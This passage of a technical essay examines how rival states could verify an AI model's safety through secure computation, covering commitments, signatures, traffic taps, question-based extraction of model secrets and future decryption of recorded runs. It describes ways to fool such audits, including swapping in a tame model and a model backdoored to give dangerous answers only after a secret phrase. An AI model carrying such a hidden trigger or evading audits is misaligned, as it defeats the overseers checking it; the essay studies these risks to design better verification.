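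When the parties used the finished BERT model, the polynomial check took up to a few minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 7-billion-parameter model would take several hours. Between 35 and 66 percent of the overhead came from converting shares from 64-bit arithmetic to the large prime. These measurements are for three parties with an honest majority, so two rivals without a third party would need longer. But once the states have checked the shared weights, they can reuse them for later questions without another check.

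### Models signed by a certifier

A commitment comes from State A itself, but a signature could come from someone who has examined the model. In *Compute, but Verify*, Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) point out that MPC's traditional guarantees don't cover corrupted inputs. They show how to add signed inputs to any protocol based on linear secret sharing, such as SPDZ.

Dalskov developed earlier tools for the same purpose, partly because a company might enter a different model from the one that a regulator had approved as fair. Ordinary signature schemes hash the message first. Dalskov uses a scheme by David Pointcheval and Olivier Sanders that doesn't. The certifier's secret key consists of the numbers x and y₁ to y_d, and the signature on the weights is a pair of points on an elliptic curve. The point σ₁ is random, and

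σ₂ = (x + w₁y₁ + … + w_d y_d) · σ₁.

To verify the signature, the parties compute a similar sum with the public counterparts of the y's. This step again multiplies secret weights only by public values, so each party can work on its own shares. They then open a single value, which is 1 if the signature is valid and random otherwise.

In Dalskov's two-party test, verifying a signature on one million numbers took 221 billion processor cycles, or about a minute at 3.6 gigahertz. Dalskov's estimates for real image classifiers are slower per parameter, at 80 seconds for 0.5 million parameters and 10 minutes for 4.2 million. At these rates, 7 billion weights would take between 5 and 13 days on the same kind of machine, though the states could split the computation among many machines. The public key has one curve point per weight, or about 670 gigabytes in total. As in Arc, the parties need to check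 a model only once.

Rivals would have trouble finding a certifier, because whoever examines the weights could leak them. Dalskov's tools also let the parties sign shared data with a shared key, so the two states could sign the weights together without State B seeing them. This takes one secure multiplication per weight, about as many as generating one token. In a later test, the states could use the signature to check that State A had entered the same model, but no independent expert would have examined the model.

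For a series of tests, the states could keep the shares and MACs from the first run. State A can't change a stored weight without guessing the MAC key α, and later versions of SPDZ can use the same key for several computations. With a 64-bit prime, each state would have to store 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for 7 billion weights. However, the states have to discard all of this after a failed MAC check, so State A could send a false share on purpose and enter a different model when the states start again. Storing the MACs therefore saves time, but the states still need a commitment to the weights.

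### Is the tested model the one in use?

All these methods tie the test to an earlier event. If State A committed to the tame copy from the start, the check proves only that State A has entered that copy.

Early commitments make it harder for a state to enter a different model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, gives the example of a rule requiring states to commit to every saved version of a model during training, and to the data used between versions. The rule would also cover the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold matters because the same weights can be harmless under one set of instructions and dangerous with different instructions and tools.

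MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which comes from the institute that published Scher and Thiergart's study, suggests that inspectors could require the weights and code in an enclave to be verifiably the same during the test as during training or deployment. Someone then has to observe what State A deploys. The *System overview* draft proposes to do this by recording the traffic of data centres:

1. Simple devices on the cables, called network taps, hash everything that passes and send State B only the hashes.
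2. State A keeps the original traffic and a list of what its machines were supposedly doing.
3. State B picks hashes at random, and State A has to produce the data behind them.
4. Computers in a sealed area of State A's data centre rerun the request on the declared model, compare the answer with the record and release only an agreed verdict.

If State A served its users with W while declaring W′, the recomputed answers would differ from the recorded ones. If 1 percent of the answers came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

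The comparison is hard because AI chips round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. The draft proposes logging everything that determines this order, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip processed together.

Rerunning a sample uses State A's weights and its users' prompts, but State B's only secret is its choice of sample. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore enough, and the states could do without the sealed area. The draft cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 300 samples would take less than three days on a single chip. But such proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside one is an open problem, so for now State B might have to accept a close statistical match.

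Arc can link the audited model to the model in use without taps. Each answer comes with a receipt that contains a signed commitment to the model. If the user later asks for an audit, the owner has to enter a model that matches the receipt. State B could subscribe to State A's public chatbot, collect receipts and insist on testing the committed model. Because a public chatbot runs outside any secure computation, State A would have to attach a proof to each answer that the committed model produced it. State B would learn nothing from the receipts about models that State A reserves for its military.

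Taps are similarly limited, since they cover only the data centres that State B knows about. They also depend on guards and inspectors, and on equipment that engineers have yet to build and test against attacks. Even a perfect record would not expose a model that State A had trained to give dangerous answers only after a secret phrase, because the weights would be the same in the test and in use, and State B wouldn't know the phrase.

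### How would an inspector recognise a real warhead?

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same difficulty. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, the host country could present a dummy and keep the real weapon. The inspectors can't open the object to check because its design is secret.

Engineers built information barriers to protect the design. The *System overview* draft describes two of them. CIVET analyses radiation measurements on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only a go or no-go result. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum. Like secure computation, these devices protect a secret during a measurement, but the host still chooses which object to measure.

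Inspectors can check an object's attributes, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, but a host with plutonium to spare could build a dummy that passes. They can instead compare the object with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in zero knowledge. The host secretly preloads neutron detectors so that a real warhead would bring each one to the same total, say 1,000. If the warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a detector, the host preloads 700. A matching object brings every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. The inspectors decide at random which detectors to use on the reference and which on the object under test, so the host can't tailor the preloaded counts to a dummy.

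A match shows that two objects are alike, and a commitment can do the same for two models, but someone still has to establish that the reference is genuine. For warheads, the usual suggestion is to pick one at random from a deployed missile and guard it until it is measured, since a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to fit many of them with dummies. For an AI model, State B could demand, without warning, a commitment to whatever model is serving State A's users at that moment.

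State B could also check the model's attributes by mixing ordinary mathematics and programming questions into the test. A much smaller model would do worse on them than expected from State A's published results, but a full-sized model trained to refuse biology questions would pass.

The comparison with warheads fails because models can be copied. Once inspectors have taken a warhead from a missile, that missile no longer has it. But State A can hand over a genuine model and run another version elsewhere an hour later, at almost no expense. One well-chosen sample is therefore worth less for AI than for warheads, and the recording has to continue for as long as the agreement does.

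### Questions designed to extract the model

State B can also choose its input freely. Dalskov notes that MPC doesn't prevent model stealing, because these attacks exploit the result the other party is supposed to see.

Even a bare score can reveal more than State A expects, including how the model answered individual questions. Suppose State B enters one question once, another twice and a third four times, doubling the number each time up to a ninth question that it enters 256 times. These fill 511 of the 1,000 places, and harmless questions fill the rest. If the score is 293, which is 256 + 32 + 4 + 1, State B knows that the model gave dangerous answers to the first, third, sixth and ninth questions and to none of the other five.

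This is still far from stealing the 1.6 trillion bits of a model with 100 billion weights, because the form of the output limits how many of them can leak. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Output of one test | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Score on 1,000 questions | 10 bits |
| Full text of answers, one million tokens | 17 million bits |
| The same, with a 16-bit probability for every possible token | 1.6 trillion bits |

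With 20 scored tests a year, State B could learn at most 200 bits, or about 12 weights' worth. It could realistically find out whether the model knows a particular fact, such as a detail of a secret weapons programme. Full answers would let it train an imitation of the model. Probabilities are the most dangerous output. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of output to recover the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The 1.6 trillion bits in the table are an upper limit, because the probabilities depend on one another.

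State A can therefore insist on a coarse output and a fixed number of tests. Rounding the score to the nearest 5 percent leaves 21 possible results, or 4.4 bits, and prevents most of the trick with repeated questions. The states can also agree on the grading rule in advance, so that State B can't use it to pick out particular features of an answer. Arc similarly limits audits to functions from an approved list and to predictions that the system has actually made. Failed runs and reruns of recorded traffic should both count towards the limit on tests, because a deliberate fault can carry one bit. The *System overview* draft suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which an investigation begins.

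These limits make State A's substitution easier to hide, because an inspector who sees only "pass" gets no clues from the model's answers. An inspector who could read them might notice that the model writes fluently about chemistry but refuses every question about pathogens, and ask whether users get the same refusals.

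## Could a recorded run be decrypted decades later?

State B can follow every rule of the protocol and keep its transcript. If mathematicians later break the encryption, or engineers build a large quantum computer, State B can read what State A hid from it decades before. State A cannot detect this, because the MAC check and the deterrence factor ε apply only to a state that deviates from the protocol. Malicious security is therefore no better than semi-honest security against this attack.

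Governments keep their rivals' messages for decades. Venona, a US Army codebreaking project, began work in 1943 on a store of encrypted Soviet telegrams. The codebreakers could decipher some of them because Soviet staff had used some pages of random key twice. The project was still deciphering telegrams from the 1940s when it closed in 1980.

The score needs protection from forgery only during the run. To pass off a false score, State A has to forge a MAC before State B accepts the result, so learning the key α in 2050 would not help. But secrecy has to last as long as the secret matters. The same difference affects ordinary internet security, where engineers have adopted quantum-resistant encryption faster than quantum-resistant signatures because of the threat of later decryption (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

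### What a later break would reveal

Random masks hide every value opened in SPDZ's online phase, so that phase leaves nothing to decrypt. The offline phase is the weak point because the states create the masks there by exchanging encrypted shares.

Suppose State A's model contains a weight of 42, and the states work modulo 101. State A hides the weight with a mask, r = 90, of which State A holds the share 60 and State B holds the share 30. State A first sends State B an encryption of its 60 so that the states can compute a MAC on r. Later in the run, it announces 42 − 90 = −48, which is 53 modulo 101. If State B can decrypt the recorded message in 2050, it adds 60 and 30 to get the mask, then adds 53 to get 143, which is 42 modulo 101. In LowGear, State A encrypts all its shares under one key, so State B only has to break that key to get the whole model.

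Protocols that prepare triples with oblivious transfer have a similar weak point. Oblivious transfer extension typically starts from 128 slow public-key transfers and uses a hash function or a cipher to turn them into many more. Anyone who breaks those 128 can work out the rest from the transcript.

With garbled circuits, the risk falls mainly on the garbler. In the usual design, the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret string. If State B, as the evaluator, later breaks a single oblivious transfer, it gets both labels for one bit of its question. Their difference gives it the second label for every other wire, so it can decrypt all four entries of each gate's table. In an AND gate, three entries contain the same output label, and the fourth belongs to the inputs 1 and 1. This shows State B which input labels stand for 1, so it can work out State A's weights from the labels it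 received during the run.

In homomorphic inference, State B encrypts its questions and State A stores the ciphertexts, so a later break exposes the questions. State A's weights are safer because their secrecy doesn't depend on the encryption. State A applies them unencrypted to State B's ciphertexts, and State B already has the decryption key, so State A only has to add enough random noise to hide its calculation.

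However, systems such as BumbleBee use oblivious transfer for the comparisons. If State B later broke those transfers, it could learn State A's shares of the hidden values and add its own to recover those values. It would then know the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix. For a matrix with 12,000 columns, 12,000 independent inputs are enough to solve for the weights, and a test of a million tokens would probably supply them.

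| Part of the protocol | What has to stay hard | Does a large quantum computer break it? | What a break exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ online phase | Nothing, if the masks stay secret | No | Nothing |
| SPDZ preparation with homomorphic encryption | Ring-LWE, a lattice problem | Not by any known practical method | Both states' inputs |
| SPDZ preparation with oblivious transfer | Usually elliptic curves, plus a hash function or cipher | Yes, through the elliptic curves | Both states' inputs |
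| Garbled tables | A cipher such as AES | No, with long enough keys | The garbler's input |
| Transfer of the evaluator's labels | Usually elliptic curves | Yes | The garbler's input |
| Homomorphic inference | Ring-LWE | Not by any known practical method | The encrypting state's input |
| Function secret sharing | A cipher such as AES | No, with long enough keys | Both states' inputs |

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly and break elliptic-curve cryptography. The best general quantum attack on symmetric ciphers is Lov Grover's search, which needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key. Doubling the key length to 256 bits raises that to about 2¹²⁸ steps. AES has also held up against cryptanalysis. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher, but the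 attack did not affect any system in use.

Elliptic curves may fail sooner. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say which systems were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from official guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, another cryptographer, heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. If they are right, State B might not need a quantum computer to read transfers recorded today.

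Replacing the elliptic curves is fairly easy, because only the 128 initial transfers use them. Cryptographers have built oblivious transfer from lattice problems since 2008. Deciding how far to trust those problems is harder.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Most lattice encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose the secret is the pair 4 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The owner uses the coefficients 12 and 30 to compute 12 · 4 + 30 · 9 = 318, which is 15 modulo 101. The owner then adds a small random error, in this case 1, and publishes the coefficients and the result, 16. Without the errors, two such equations would give away the secret. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

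In unstructured LWE, every equation has its own list of coefficients. Ring-LWE saves space by getting n equations from a single list, where n is the degree of the ring. It shifts the list by one place for each new equation and changes the sign of any number that wraps around. Module-LWE combines k of these blocks, where k is the rank. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rely on Module-LWE.

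On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which one of its AI models had found. Leaving out smaller factors, it takes

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank and n is a power of two. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly with n than the running time of earlier attacks. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers in principle (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote this before the paper was out). Aaronson also saw no imminent danger, since the attack needs a quantum computer and has enormous constants.

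The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had seen the results two weeks earlier, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and raise k to increase security. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but expects improvements to the attack in the near future.

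On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their transition (NIST, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by NIST experts (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), had already set out which older standards need replacing.

### What the results mean for SPDZ and homomorphic inference

Neither the cost estimate nor NIST's declaration covers the encryption in SPDZ or homomorphic inference. These mostly use Ring-LWE with rank 1 and a degree of several thousand or more, because a larger ring packs more numbers into each ciphertext and allows more multiplication.

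Both differences favour the new attack. But *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson noted that the attack's running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial of the rank. The effect on encryption in use may therefore depend on whether someone can reduce this growth. It protects Ring-LWE least, because Ring-LWE has the lowest possible rank. If the other settings stay the same, the exponent in the running time of the best earlier attacks grows roughly in proportion to the degree, n, so it rises about 32-fold from n = 256 to n = 8,192. The new attack's exponent grows with the square of log₂ n, from 8² = 64 to 13² = 169, or 2.6-fold.

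This doesn't mean anyone can break SPDZ's encryption now. If the exponent is above 1,000 at n = 256, scaling it by 169/64 puts it above 2,600 at n = 8,192. The lower rank should reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot, and Ryan points out that the modulus and the size of the errors also matter greatly. Designers aim to make earlier attacks take about 2¹²⁸ operations, so the new attack would have to improve enormously to beat them. But State A needs to know whether the encryption will hold for decades, and the people best placed to judge expect the attack to improve.

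Doubts about structured LWE predate November. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that the 2012 proof of Ring-LWE's hardness starts from ideal lattices, which no expert would now rely on. Unstructured LWE has a better but imperfect record. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes about 2^(n / ln ln n) steps for some settings, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Since ln ln n is only 2.2 at n = 8,192, the result matters more for theory than for practice.

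False alarms are also common. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE, but withdrew the claim within days because of a bug (Cryptography Engineering, *A quick post on Chen's algorithm*, 2024). Another claim failed in 2026. While it was still unresolved, fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* warned that such a break would also affect fully homomorphic encryption.

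*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends parameters large enough to withstand advances made with AI. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but the advice is sensible for secrets that must be kept for a long time. Larger parameters make the protocol slower, and switching homomorphic encryption to unstructured lattices would slow it even more, because at n = 8,192, one list of 8,192 coefficients would become a table of about 67 million entries.

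Oblivious transfer is a less demanding way to use unstructured lattices, since the states need only 128 initial transfers. Even with keys of 20 kilobytes each, these would take a few megabytes. The states would rely on hash functions and ciphers for the rest of the preparation, which would increase the traffic between them.

Combining two kinds of encryption, as CIRG encourages, is harder with oblivious transfer than with ordinary messages. The sender can split each message into two random-looking parts and send them through two different transfer protocols. Both protocols would have to fail before the receiver could read the message it didn't choose. But the receiver has to make the same choice in both, so breaking either one may reveal that choice. Danny Harnik and colleagues showed in 2005 that no general method can combine two protocols safely, but that three are enough if at most one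 fails.

### Why two states cannot do without an assumption

Better design cannot remove the need for a hard problem. Suppose State A has a bit x, State B has a bit y, and both want to learn x · y and nothing else. Each state's messages depend only on its own bit, its own random numbers and the messages so far. The probability of any complete conversation t is therefore a product:

Pr[t | x, y] = a(t, x) · b(t, y).

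If y is 0, the result is 0 whatever x is, so State B may not learn x. Conversations must then be equally likely for both values of x:

a(t, 0) · b(t, 0) = a(t, 1) · b(t, 0).

So a(t, 0) = a(t, 1) for every conversation that can occur when y is 0. By the same argument, b(t, 0) = b(t, 1) for every conversation that can occur when x is 0. Both equations hold for every conversation that can occur when both bits are 0, so each of these conversations has the same probability for all four pairs of bits. For each pair, these probabilities add up to 1, so no other conversation occurs. If State A holds x = 1, it sees the same conversations whether y is 0 or 1 and cannot work out the result.

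Allowing a tiny chance of error doesn't help. A test of an AI model contains this problem whenever only one of two possible models gives a dangerous answer, and only to one of two possible questions. If two states run such a test over nothing but an ordinary communication line, a recording of the run must reveal more than the score to someone with unlimited computing power.

The states can, however, choose whose secret is at risk. In one form of oblivious transfer, the receiver sends a single public key that looks equally random whichever message the receiver wants, so no future computer can recover the choice. If State A garbles the circuits and State B fetches its labels this way, State B's questions stay secret for ever, and only the secrecy of State A's weights depends on a computational assumption. The states would have to use a slow public-key transfer for every bit of the questions,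 because oblivious transfer extension would make the secrecy of the questions depend on an assumption too. At a tenth of a millisecond each, 12 million transfers take 20 minutes on one processor core.

The size of the garbled circuit limits this arrangement to small models. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 500 AND gates, so a model with 100 billion weights would need about 1.6 petabytes of tables per token.

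### Random numbers from a dealer or a third state

If a neutral State C joins and at most one of the three states is corrupt, secrecy need not depend on any hard computational problem. State B's records then contain only one share of each secret, which no future computer can decrypt. State B could still tap the line between State A and State C and add the intercepted shares to its own. Ordinary encryption on that line would only postpone the leak, so the states need guarded cables or one-time pads, which are random keys as long as the messages. State C would also have to destroy its shares after the run. Many fast three-party systems use a cipher to generate their random numbers from short seeds, so their secrecy still depends on that cipher.

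One-time pads can't directly protect State A from State B, because they keep out eavesdroppers and State B is the intended recipient of the messages. The same is true of quantum key distribution, which produces such pads by exchanging photons.

If a dealer supplies the triples and MACs, two states can run SPDZ without exchanging any ciphertexts, and a recording of the run would be useless without the dealer's numbers. The dealer could send this material by courier. For example, a model with 60 layers that handles lists of 12,000 numbers has about 100 billion weights. One mask per weight, with its MAC, takes 1.6 terabytes for each state. The matrix products need about 11.5 million more numbers per token, or 184 megabytes. The feed-forward parts apply a non-linear function 2.9 million times per token, which adds 8.6 gigabytes if each application takes a single comparison that uses about 125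 one-bit triples of 24 bytes. For a million tokens, each state would receive about 9 petabytes, which would fit on 300 disks of 30 terabytes that a lorry could carry.

The dealer would have to destroy its own copy of the masks afterwards. Three dealers in different countries would be safer, because the states can combine one triple from each into a single triple that stays secret if one dealer leaks. Function secret sharing would reduce the amount of data to deliver, but its short keys rely on a cipher.

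### Everlasting security and quantum transfer

A protocol has everlasting security if the problem it relies on has to stay hard only while the protocol runs. Publicly auditable computation, for example, uses commitments of the form C = gˣ · hʳ. For every possible x there is an r that gives the same C, so the commitment never reveals x. Someone with a quantum computer in 2050 could open it to a false value, but by then the audit would be long over.

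The argument about conversations rules out everlasting secrecy for both states on an ordinary line, because it applies even to a state that follows the protocol and keeps its records. The states could get around this by sending more random data than anyone can store. To exceed one exabyte of storage, a link of 100 gigabits per second would have to run for about two and a half years, and neither state could be sure how much the other can store.

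Quantum communication is more promising. In quantum oblivious transfer, the sender encodes random bits in single photons, choosing one of two settings for each. The receiver measures each photon with a setting chosen at random. The right setting gives the bit, and the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the bit. Then:

1. The receiver commits to its settings and results.
2. The sender picks a sample for the receiver to open, to check that the receiver really has measured the photons.
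3. The sender announces the correct settings, and the receiver sorts the remaining photons into a group it measured correctly and a group it didn't.
4. The receiver names the two groups in an order that depends on the message it wants. The sender masks one message with the bits of each group, so the receiver can read only one.

In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and separately Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved that two parties cannot make secure commitments without some assumption, even with quantum communication. But here the commitments have to bind the receiver only until the check is over, because a later breakthrough cannot bring back a photon that has already been measured. If the commitments also hide the settings for ever, both states get everlasting secrecy.

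Speed is the main limit. Multiplying 100 billion pairs of 64-bit numbers by oblivious transfer takes 64 masked numbers for each pair, or about 4 · 10¹⁴ bits per token. A quantum link that delivered a million secure bits per second would take 13 years to supply enough for one token. Using a cipher to stretch the link's output would be much faster, but secrecy would again depend on the cipher.

### Could the states destroy the records?

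The two states could agree to destroy all records under supervision as soon as both accept the score. But State A would need to be sure that State B had not made a copy, so guards would have to prevent copying as well as tampering.

The volume of traffic offers little protection against later decryption. A large test with malicious security might send hundreds of petabytes, but State B needs only the masked weights, the ciphertexts that contain State A's shares of the masks, and its own shares, which a short seed can reproduce. At 8 bytes per masked weight and perhaps 60 bytes per encrypted share, 100 billion weights take about 7 terabytes, which fits on one disk. Destroying the records also conflicts with keeping signed logs for crashes and certificates, so the states would have to settle any dispute before destroying them.

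### How long do the secrets matter?

Model weights lose much of their value quickly. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, and researchers now use it as a small test model. A rival that decrypted today's best model in 2050 would probably gain little commercially. The weights might still reveal secrets from the training data or weaknesses that later models share. Military models may also stay in service longer.

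Questions about biological weapons can stay dangerous for much longer, because the biology does not change. State B can write new questions if it fears that State A will train on the old ones, but that won't make a recipe in the old ones harmless. The United States automatically declassifies many documents after 25 years, but exempts information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

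If the chance of a break were h in each year, a recording would stay secret for L years with probability

(1 − h)ᴸ.

If h were 2 percent, an illustrative figure, weights that matter for three years would have a 94 percent chance of staying secret that long, and questions that matter for 50 years would have a 36 percent chance. State B could reduce the danger by leaving hazardous details out of its questions and testing related but harmless knowledge instead, though a high score would then be weaker evidence that the model is dangerous.
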